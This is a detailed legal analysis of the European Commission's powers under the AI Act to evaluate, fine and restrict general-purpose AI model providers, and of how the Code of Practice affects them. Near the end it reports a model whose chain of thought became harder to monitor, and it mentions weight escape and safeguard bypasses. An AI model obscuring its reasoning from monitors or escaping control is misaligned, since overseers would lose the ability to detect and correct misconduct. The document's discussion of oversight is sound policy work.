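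Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. This covers trade secrets "including source code", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*. The article does not mention model weights, but a company that keeps its weights secret could easily show that they are also a trade secret.

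The article requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures, and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The Implementing Regulation extends these rules to independent experts. It also binds the experts, even after their work ends, to the professional secrecy that the EU treaties impose on officials.

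The Commission may not delete material from an evaluation for a long time. It has five years to fine a provider, but steps in an investigation can restart that period repeatedly, normally up to a maximum of ten years. The Commission could reasonably keep test results as evidence for that long. It would have a weaker reason to keep a copy of the weights, if it ever had one, unless the provider disputed the results and the tests had to be repeated.

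Article 78 also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them and the exchange is necessary. This could be useful if, for example, British and European evaluators found the same dangerous weakness. The provision does not distinguish between test results and a model's weights, so a provider negotiating the conditions of access might ask the Commission to agree not to share the weights.

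Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation sets a specific technical standard for securing weights or code. Article 14 of the Implementing Regulation requires providers to send information digitally and sign documents with a qualified electronic signature. This signature proves who sent a document and that nobody has changed it, but does not keep the contents secret. The Commission may issue technical specifications for transmission and can add further protections to the conditions of an access decision.

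The rules for experts are similarly general. The Commission must check that an expert has, or has access to, security protocols, but the rules set no required level of protection against, for example, a foreign intelligence service. If an expert's security fails, the Commission can end the appointment, but that would not recover a stolen file. These gaps are a strong practical reason to leave model weights on the provider's machines.

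Experts may also take what they learn to their next employer. Outside advisers who see confidential files in fining proceedings must tell the Commission if, within three years of the investigation, they take a job with a company in the same market. Article 3 has no such rule for evaluators, who may have seen a model's source code. Their duty of secrecy continues, but the Commission might never learn that they had joined a competitor.

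### The people available to do the work

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary answer by Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support.

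Later figures are slightly lower. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official who counted 145 staff in the whole Office, including 38 in the safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that put the safety unit at about 40 people and said the Office was still building its technical know-how. The sources probably describe the same team on different dates or count its staff differently.

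Not everyone counted in these figures is free to run evaluations, because the safety staff also have to read providers' reports, follow up incidents and prepare information requests. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that the Office should therefore concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

The Office may gain more staff. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported on 31 July that the Office was expanding by 38 people. Soares more cautiously says that the Commission had proposed 38 extra posts, which still depended on the 2027 EU budget.

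The Office was also slow to fill its senior technical posts. It was created in June 2024 but had no head of AI safety until the appointment of Matthieu Delescluse, reported in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The post of lead scientific adviser, which was to focus particularly on testing and evaluating models, was vacant in May 2025 (Euronews, 2025) and still vacant that December.

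The European Commission announced in August that Alessandro Abate is now the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Abate is a professor at Oxford who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, including autonomous ones (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). He also appeared on the Commission's list of scientific panel members in November. The independence rules concern ties to AI companies, so they do not stop him from holding both roles, although the panel is supposed to advise the Office from outside.

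In principle, the scientific panel could supply evaluators quickly, but in late 2026 it was only beginning its own work on evaluations. At its meeting on 23 November, members were still discussing the scope of their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By then they had helped write questions for the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but writing such questions takes far less time and equipment than testing a model.

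## What follows a refusal or a worrying result

Article 101 makes failure to give access for an evaluation a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access even if its model is safe and it meets every other duty under the Act. The other grounds are infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, and failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. Without the separate ground, a provider hiding an infringement could gain by refusing access, because the Commission would have to prove the infringement without seeing the evidence.

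An outright refusal plainly meets the condition that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider has a better defence if it tried to give access but the cloud company hosting its model would not let the evaluators in.

A provider that gives only partial access can also fail to comply. If the access decision specifies source code and the provider only opens an API account, it has not given the access requested. The same is true if it secretly substitutes a less risky version of its model, and the Commission could probably also fine it for supplying misleading information.

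### The size of the fine

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million |
| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
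| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

The €15 million limit is harsh for small companies. A start-up with an annual turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of it. For most fines concerning AI systems, the Act holds small companies to the lower of the two limits, and the Digital Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger ones. Article 101 has no such rule for model providers.

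These are upper limits. The fine must be proportionate, and in setting it the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or a code of practice. A provider that gave full access a week late should therefore pay far less than one that never gave any.

Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention its parent company's. In competition cases, the Commission can usually count the turnover of the whole group. It would presumably want to do the same if the provider were a small subsidiary of a large company, but the provider could dispute that reading of the article.

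### The procedure for imposing a fine

The Commission first opens proceedings. It then sends the provider preliminary findings, which set out what it thinks the provider did wrong. It must let the provider respond before deciding on a fine.

After receiving the findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, but they may not show it to their client. The provider cannot see internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel unless the Commission needs to disclose something in them to prove the infringement.

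Unredacted access could harm anyone whose documents are in the file. CCIA Europe objected that it could expose trade secrets, and that one week was too short for a company to oppose the disclosure of information it considers confidential. The Commission kept the one-week period in the final text. Uuk was more concerned about companies that build products on a model and complain about its provider, because the provider could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off their access. He asked for an explicit rule keeping complainants' identities confidential, but the final text has none.

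The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, up from 14 in the draft. CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The reply cannot exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or nearly 40,000 words in total. Annexes containing evidence do not count towards the limit if they are proportionate. CCIA Europe also wanted the Commission to be able to waive the page limit, but the final text does not allow this. It does not provide for an oral hearing either.

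If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, that company can comment first. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider gave misleading information, broke its commitments, or has a model whose systemic risks have changed significantly. The final text introduces these reasons with "including", so the Commission can reopen for other reasons too. CCIA Europe had asked for reopening only on significant new evidence.

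The Commission has no deadline for finishing a case. Christoph points out that none of its early proceedings under the Digital Services Act led to a fine in the first year. The public may also learn little about the outcome. Uuk asked for published summaries of evaluation results, but neither Article 101 nor the Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to publish such summaries or its fining decisions.

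### How long the Commission has

The Commission can fine a provider within five years of the conduct. If the conduct is ongoing, the five years start when the conduct ends, so a provider probably cannot escape a fine by refusing access until the time runs out.

A request for access is one of the steps that restart the five-year limitation period. Any time the Commission's decision is before the EU courts extends the ten-year outer limit.

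Suppose a provider leaves its model weights poorly protected until it fixes the fault on 1 March 2027. The Commission would normally have five years, until March 2032, to fine it. If the Commission requests access on 3 November 2031 to investigate the fault, the five years start again and run until November 2036. An information request in June 2036 would restart them again, but a ten-year limit, counted from the fix, ends the period in March 2037. If a court case about the Commission's decision lasts 18 months, that limit moves to September 2038.

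CCIA Europe wanted each step to pause the period instead of restarting it, and wanted the ten-year limit to be absolute. Uuk supported the Commission's approach because it matches the rules in competition law and the Digital Services Act, and because complex investigations take time. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period as well.

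### What an evaluation can lead to

An evaluation can also lead the Commission to demand changes to the model. Under Article 93, where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission can request a provider to:

- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

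The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not carry them out.

The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission presumably needs evidence from the evaluation rather than just suspicion, but it does not have to show that anyone has already been harmed. Suppose it evaluates the model made by Tarn, the fictional company, and finds that the published trick still bypasses the safeguards in 40 of 100 attempts, and that the model then breaks into a copy of a hospital's network. That would very likely be enough. The Commission could ask Tarn to block the trick, monitor for similar attacks and limit the model's access to hacking tools until a new test shows that the fix works.

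The first item in the list does not cover Article 55, which sets the security and risk duties for models with systemic risk. If evaluators find that any Halden engineer can copy the model's weights, the Commission cannot use that item to request compliance. It can request mitigation if the fault raises a serious concern about systemic risk, or it can fine Halden for infringing Article 55.

The Commission can use its mitigation power only after an evaluation, so a provider can block that power by refusing access. But Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission restricts or withdraws a model, which seems odd because those measures are harsher. A court might well require evidence of an infringement or a serious risk before accepting that withdrawal was "necessary and appropriate", and it would ask whether a milder measure could have worked.

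Restricting a model that customers use through an API could mean disabling a dangerous feature or limiting access to vetted customers. Withdrawing it would mean switching off access in the EU. Recall matters more when customers have their own copies. The developer of an open-weight model can remove it from a public repository but cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can start another structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules. Tarn might prefer to commit to a fix that its own engineers designed, and the Commission would get a result sooner.

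It is less clear what happens if Tarn breaks its commitments. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure the Commission requested, but Tarn offered the commitments itself. The Commission could reopen proceedings it had closed, or request the same steps as a measure and fine Tarn if it still did not take them. For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the Digital Omnibus, expressly allows fines for breaking a binding commitment.

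### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including stopping the supply of a model, before it has finished investigating. It can do so in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears at first examination to show one. It therefore cannot use Article 5(3) against a dangerous model whose provider appears to have followed all the rules.

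The Commission can order these measures only before it opens fining proceedings. Uuk supported the power but called this limit arbitrary, because serious risks can emerge during a long investigation. He also asked for confirmation that the power covers models already on sale. It probably does, since the Act's definition of making a model available includes continued supply.

CCIA Europe argued that the Commission has no power to impose interim measures on models, because the Act does not mention such measures for them and an implementing regulation cannot create new powers. The objection is strong, because the Commission adopted the Implementing Regulation under provisions that allow detailed rules on evaluations and on fining proceedings, and an order to stop selling a model falls under neither. The regulation's recitals do not explain where the power comes from.

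The Commission's best answer is the Court of Justice's ruling in *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). Camera Care, a Belfast business selling and repairing professional cameras, complained that the manufacturer Hasselblad had cut off its supplies, and asked the Commission to restore them during the investigation. The Commission replied that it had no legal basis to do this because the competition regulation at the time did not mention interim measures.

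The Court disagreed, holding that the Commission's power to order companies to end infringements included the power to take temporary measures when a final order might otherwise come too late to matter. It allowed such measures only in urgent cases where there was a risk of serious and irreparable damage or an intolerable situation for the public interest. The measures had to be temporary and go no further than necessary, and the companies had to keep their procedural rights.

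By the same reasoning, the power to have a model withdrawn under Article 93 could include a power to suspend its supply temporarily. But Article 5(3) ties interim measures to fining proceedings, and a fine is just as effective if the model stays on sale in the meantime. EU legislators have also since written interim powers into law, as they did in the Digital Services Act, so the lack of an express power in the AI Act is harder to dismiss than it would have been in 1980.

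Article 5(3) therefore has a weak legal basis in Article 101 and a plausible but untested one in Article 93. It is also weak in practice, because Article 101 does not list breaching an interim order as a ground for a fine. In an emergency, it would be legally safer for the Commission to request a restriction directly under Article 93. It can do so without an evaluation, and without a prior hearing if the matter is too urgent to wait for one.

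CCIA Europe had asked for an express right to be heard before interim measures and a requirement to prove a "direct and immediate" risk. The final wording contains neither, although the general right to comment under Article 94 still applies.

### Periodic penalty payments

A periodic penalty payment is a sum a company owes for each day it fails to obey an order. It suits a refusal of access better than a single fine because the total keeps rising until the provider allows access.

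The AI Act does not appear to let the Commission impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. Article 101 mentions them once, in the sentence on setting "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the Implementing Regulation mentions them in its rules on limitation periods. Neither sets out the grounds, procedure or maximum amount for these payments, as Uuk pointed out about the Act and the draft regulation. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital gatekeepers, set out all three. The references in the AI Act look like they were left over from a text used as a template, and a court is unlikely to accept a penalty based on them.

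The Omnibus further weakens the Commission's position. In July 2026, the legislators gave the AI Office an express power to impose periodic payments in cases about AI systems but did not add one for models. The payments can reach 5 percent of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion would pay up to about €2.7 million a day, which after 219 days would equal the maximum fine for refusing access to a model.

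A company that makes both a chatbot and its underlying model could face these payments if it obstructs an investigation of the chatbot, but the AI Office could not lawfully investigate the chatbot just to gain access to the model.

### Challenging a decision in court

A provider can ask the General Court to annul an access decision, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It might argue that the Commission had no ground for an evaluation, failed to consult the AI Board, gave inadequate reasons or demanded more access than the evaluation needed. The provider cannot challenge preliminary findings separately. In 1981, the Court of Justice rejected IBM's attempt to do this in a competition case, because such findings are only a step towards a decision.

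Going to court does not suspend the access decision. In its order in *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of The European Communities* (1981), the Court of Justice explained that bringing an action does not suspend a measure, but that the judges can suspend it if circumstances require it. A provider that sues and withholds access in the meantime risks a fine if it loses.

To have a Commission decision suspended until the court rules, the provider must show that it has an arguable case and that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable damage. The judge also weighs the provider's interests against the public's. The provider would have its best chance against a demand for a copy of the model weights, because a later judgment could not undo a leak. An order to open a few read-only accounts would be much harder to suspend, and a fine usually causes no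 irreparable damage because the Commission can refund it.

The judge can act within days if necessary. In *IMS Health Inc. v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the president of the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, suspended the Commission's interim measures against the company until he had ruled on its request for relief. A provider ordered to take its model off the market could ask for a similar suspension.

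If the court annuls an access decision after the tests, the provider can argue that the Commission must not use the results against it. In competition cases, companies can rely on that rule to exclude evidence from unlawful inspections. But evaluators would still know what they had seen, so a provider worried about its secrets needs the court to suspend the decision before the tests more than it needs a later annulment.

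The court has wider powers over fines than over access decisions. It reviews whether an access decision was lawful and either annuls it or leaves it in place. Article 101 gives the court "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can also replace the Commission's amount with its own. If a provider challenges a €40 million fine, the court might cut it to €25 million, but it could also raise it.

### If a provider pays and still refuses

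A large provider usually has more to lose from leaving the EU market than from a fine. Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion and earns a fifth of it in the EU. The maximum fine would be €600 million, or about 55 days of its EU revenue. Lost revenue somewhat overstates the loss from leaving, because the company would also save the cost of serving EU customers, but a long absence would still be far more expensive than the fine.

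The fine is the greater threat to a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, and to a large company that earns less than 3 percent of its revenue in the EU. The maximum fine for the large company is more than its annual EU sales, so it might prefer to leave the EU market, though leaving would not cancel a fine for an earlier refusal.

The Commission would also find it hard to carry out a threat of withdrawal. European hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on the model, and withdrawal would harm them as well as the provider, while a fine would fall on the provider alone. The Commission would also have to enforce withdrawal through fines, because the Act does not let it block a provider's API or website itself. Most companies with European customers and staff would obey a withdrawal request anyway, but a company that refused would face another fining procedure.

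A provider that pays a fine must still give access. If it doesn't, the Commission can adopt a new access decision with a new deadline and fine the provider again if it refuses. Ignoring the new decision is a new failure, so the second fine would not punish the provider twice for the same conduct, though the provider might argue that it does. Each round would take months, and the Commission would have to send new preliminary findings and wait for a reply.

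The Commission could instead request a restriction or withdrawal under Article 93. The strength of its case would depend on what other evidence it has. Tarn's refusal, combined with published evidence that its model can attack hospitals, would make a strong case for restricting the model. Halden's refusal would support a weaker one, because nobody has shown that its weights are at risk. The Act does not let the Commission presume an infringement just because a provider refused access.

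If the provider has no assets in the EU, the Commission may struggle even to collect the first fine. National authorities can enforce payment within the EU, perhaps by collecting money that European customers owe the provider, but a court in the provider's home country may refuse to help.

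## How the Code of Practice affects what the Commission asks for

A provider that signs the Code of Practice agrees to send the AI Office much of what the Commission would otherwise have to request, including test results and safety plans. The Commission can still test the model, but it has more information when deciding whether to do so.

Most of this material comes from the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for these providers. They file the resulting documents through the secure platform EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

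### What signatories send to the AI Office

The first document is the Safety and Security Framework, in which a signatory explains how it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each main risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. For example, a tier for cyberattacks might begin where a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The framework must describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The signatory sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

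The second document is a report on each model. It must justify the decision to go ahead with the model and state what would undermine that justification. It must also contain all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, explain how the signatory scored them, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and will often need to. If a model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts at a task, there is a 59 percent chance that five random samples will include no successes.

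In the report, the signatory must also describe how it uses the model internally, including to develop other models, and how more advanced models may differ from the current one. The AI Office can therefore learn about a future model before Article 92 clearly applies to it. The report should also help the Commission write a precise access decision, for example by showing that a version with few safeguards exists.

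Signatories must send the model report by the time they place the model on the market. They can send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith, but they must then promptly send an interim report with their reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape.

Suppose a signatory notifies the Commission of its first model with systemic risk on Monday 4 January 2027 and releases the model on Monday 1 March. The signatory must approve its framework by 1 February, four weeks after the notification, which also meets a second deadline of two weeks before release. The AI Office gets the framework by 8 February. The full model report is due on 1 March, or on 22 March with the maximum delay, in which case Europeans could use the model for three weeks while the AI Office had only the interim report.

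Signatories must update a model report when something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

The third kind of document is the serious-incident report. Article 55 already requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code adds deadlines:

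| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

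The time limit for the initial report starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the signatory is doing about it. The analysis of why the model behaved as it did can come later, in updates every four weeks or in a final report within 60 days after the signatory resolves the incident. The AI Office may therefore have to decide without that analysis whether to evaluate the model.

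Signatories must also keep some documents, including detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, in case the AI Office asks for them. They must keep these documents for at least ten years after the model's release.

### Outside evaluators chosen by the provider

With two exceptions, the Code requires a signatory to have qualified outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks before releasing it, in addition to running its own tests.

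One exemption from outside testing is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the signatory must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A company's most capable new model will usually fail this test. But signatories can disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, and the Code appears to let an exempted model become the reference for the next one. A company could in principle release a series of models whose small gains add up without any outside testing, although each model must still go through the signatory's own full risk assessment.

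The other exception is for a signatory that cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It can release the model without outside tests, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

Outside evaluators have often had only limited access to the models they test, which makes their results less reliable. Under the Code, they must get adequate access, which can include:

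- the model's activations and its full written reasoning
- its logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token
- its gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would change the output
- the version with the fewest safeguards

They must also get relevant background information, enough computing power and engineering support. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. That is about 28 calendar days, which is too short to run a billion-token evaluation at 10,000 tokens a minute.

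After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The same exception applies for models that are similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

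These evaluators have a different role from the experts whom the Commission can appoint under Article 92:

| | Outside evaluators under the Code | Experts appointed by the Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses them | The provider | The Commission |
| Independence required | From the provider whose model they test | From every provider |
| Basis for their access | The provider's voluntary commitment | A binding access decision |
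| What they test | Systemic risks the provider has identified | The question in the access decision |
| How the Commission learns the results | Through available reports, subject to confidentiality agreements | Directly |

Pellworth, the invented firm that earns three-quarters of its income from three AI companies, could test a fourth company's model under the Code but, on a strict reading of the Act, could not test it for the Commission. Pellworth would also struggle to qualify under the Code to test a model from one of its three main clients, because the Code rules out financial dependence on the model's provider.

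The Code's standard is also useful for judging companies that never signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the external testing of eight companies' models, including Meta's and DeepSeek's, with these parts of the Code.

### The legal effect of signing

Article 92 makes no exception for signatories of the Code. The Code's first objective states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider complies with the Act. Only harmonised standards will create a legal presumption of compliance, and European standards bodies have yet to complete them for these duties. The European Commission (2025) describes the Code as a temporary tool until those standards are ready.

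The European Commission confirms in its questions and answers on the Code that signing does not add legal duties. Breaking the Code is not itself a ground for a fine, so to fine a signatory for sending its model report a month late, the Commission would have to show that the signatory had infringed the Act. But the signatory would lose its easiest way of proving compliance, and the AI Office would have an obvious reason to ask questions.

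The Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe its enforcement approach as collaborative, staged and proportionate. For signatories, it will concentrate on checking whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine to reflect commitments they have carried out. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers.

Providers that have not signed the Code have to report the measures they use instead and explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with the Code's. It warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

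The Code therefore serves as a standard even for companies that rejected it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, concludes from the AI Office's first information requests that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Strictly, a non-signatory has to comply only with the Act. If it can show that it controls the same risks by a quite different method, it should not be faulted for having no equivalent to a particular measure in the Code.

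The Commission also promised that during the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Under the guidelines, the Commission will also take into account that the market for outside evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent. This second allowance has no fixed end date.

### Who has signed

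In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies and organisations in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that had signed the whole Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it had to show in other ways that it met its transparency and copyright duties.

Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and said that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The Commission rejects that description. Some of the Code's details, such as the 20 business days for outside testing, do not appear in the Act, but a company that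 objects to them can prove its compliance in other ways.

The list was slightly longer on 1 August 2025, when Euronews reported about 26 signatories. The Commission's list includes no explanation for the difference, which could reflect withdrawals, mergers or corrections.

Which companies have signed the Code of Practice matters more than how many, because many signatories probably have no model with systemic risk. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

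### The path to an access decision

Suppose two companies have each released a model with systemic risk, and the AI Office suspects that both companies' tests have underestimated how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. Only one of the companies has signed the Code.

For the signatory, the AI Office can start with the model report. If the report shows the testers gave the model only ten minutes per task, the Office can ask about that in an informal dialogue and request more samples. The Commission must still send a formal request under Article 91 before it can use the compliance ground, but both the request and any access decision that follows can be narrow. API access to one version of the model, with several hours per task, might be enough.

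From the non-signatory, the AI Office has a description of the company's measures, perhaps with a gap analysis. It may need one information request to find out which tests the company ran and another to get the results. If the answers are vague, the Commission will have grounds for an evaluation fairly soon. It may also ask for broader access, since it cannot tell in advance which version or component it needs.

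The Commission's enforcement policy therefore makes a non-signatory more likely to face an access decision, but its powers are the same whether or not a company has signed. It can use the systemic-risk ground against signatories and non-signatories, and it cannot demand access just because a company declined to sign, since that is not a ground under Article 92. After a serious incident, having signed would probably make little difference. In November 2026, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more details about their incidents.

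Signing the Code can even make an access decision easier for the Commission to justify. If a signatory admits in its report that a test was weak, the Commission has a specific open question in writing. The Commission has to work harder to find such a question when a non-signatory discloses less, though the Act's duty to answer information requests limits how long this can last.

Christoph expects the difference in treatment to affect how seriously providers and other governments take EU enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. Signing would start to look like an exemption if signatories never faced an access decision, but companies would have less reason to sign if signatories faced as many as everyone else.

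### Whether the Code makes direct access less necessary

The best argument that the Code of Practice affects what the Commission asks for is practical. The AI Office's small safety team cannot test every version of every advanced model. Signatories send it model reports in a similar form, at or soon after release, without a legal dispute. The AI Office can use these reports to choose the few models and questions that justify its own evaluation.

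The Code also requires more than many companies did before. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises its requirements for outside evaluations and for public summaries of frameworks and model reports, noting that several companies had never released a safety framework and that many left safety evaluations out of what they published. It slightly overstates the second requirement, since signatories must publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Some companies also explain their compliance voluntarily. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that just before enforcement began, OpenAI had outlined how its safety work follows the Code.

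The main weakness is that much of this evidence is the provider's own account. Civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers argue in an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), that the most demanding duties depend on providers' declarations about themselves. They say the EU should be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. Outside evaluators help, but the provider chooses them and decides, within the Code's requirements, what access is adequate.

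Providers also set many of the standards by which they judge their own models. In a critique published by Tech Policy Press on 2 November, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access alone does not solve this problem. In her view, companies make value judgements that look like technical decisions, and the Code does not require companies to identify them as value judgements. She somewhat overstates the Code's legal effect by calling it a presumption of compliance, but her argument does not depend on that. She gives three examples.

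In the first, OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities and counted refusals as successes. If a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50, it scores 80 percent when refusals count as successes and 30 percent when they count as failures. OpenAI's choice is the more cautious one because it assumes that the model could have done the tasks it refused. Martino Lena accepts that the choice is defensible and that OpenAI disclosed it, but she objects that the company presented a choice about which error to prefer as an ordinary part of the method.

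The Code partly deals with this example, because signatories must explain how they scored their evaluations. Direct access would do more, because the Commission's evaluators could run the 50 refused tasks on a version of the model that does not refuse and see how many it completes, so nobody would need to assume the result.

Her second example is harder to resolve. OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought, or written reasoning, had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway and treated the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) as the main safeguard. The Code lists a less readable chain of thought as an example of what signatories should report to the AI Office. Evaluators with access could measure how often monitoring fails, but somebody would still have to decide whether missing, say, 5 percent of serious misconduct is acceptable.

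In the third example, Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examine Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena thinks this shows how much depends on a company's goodwill. Under the Code, a signatory can turn down one qualified evaluator and still meet the requirement for outside evaluation by hiring another. If it uses none, it must explain which exception applies.

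Martino Lena is right that a provider can follow the Code while deciding for itself how much risk is acceptable. She also claims that extra experts would still grade models against providers' standards, but this is more true of evaluators under the Code than of the Commission's. In an evaluation under Article 92, the Commission chooses the tests and can judge the results by its own criteria. It will need such criteria anyway to decide whether a result raises serious and substantiated concern.

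The Code is most useful as a substitute for direct access when the Commission wants to know what a provider did, such as which tests it ran and who approved the release. It is much less useful when the Commission doubts that the results are true or that the tests were demanding enough. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going beyond both the Code and occasional evaluations by placing EU safety teams inside AI companies.

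### Revisions of the Code

Martino Lena wants the next version of the Code to include a public list of the points at which providers make value judgements about a model. The AI Office would maintain the list, and providers would have to record what they decided at each point and on what principle, though they could decide as they liked. The Office could then compare providers and ask why one differed from the rest. The list would not show whether a provider's account was true, so the Office would still need access to models.

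The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by about July 2027. It may propose changes in response to new technology, new risks or experience with enforcement, but it has not committed to a date for a new text.

The Commission can clarify the Code without rewriting it. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, October 2026) interprets in detail the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It includes a checklist for assigning four roles: overseeing the risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A company that follows the checklist will find it easier to decide who should answer the AI Office's questions.

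A new version of the Code would not automatically bind existing signatories. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they would be invited to sign it and can withdraw from the Code at any time.

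## What the Commission has sought since 2025

By 6 December 2026, the European Commission had sent AI companies several rounds of formal information requests but had not announced any decision requiring access to a model. An EU agency has still tested two of the most advanced models, apparently with their developers' agreement.

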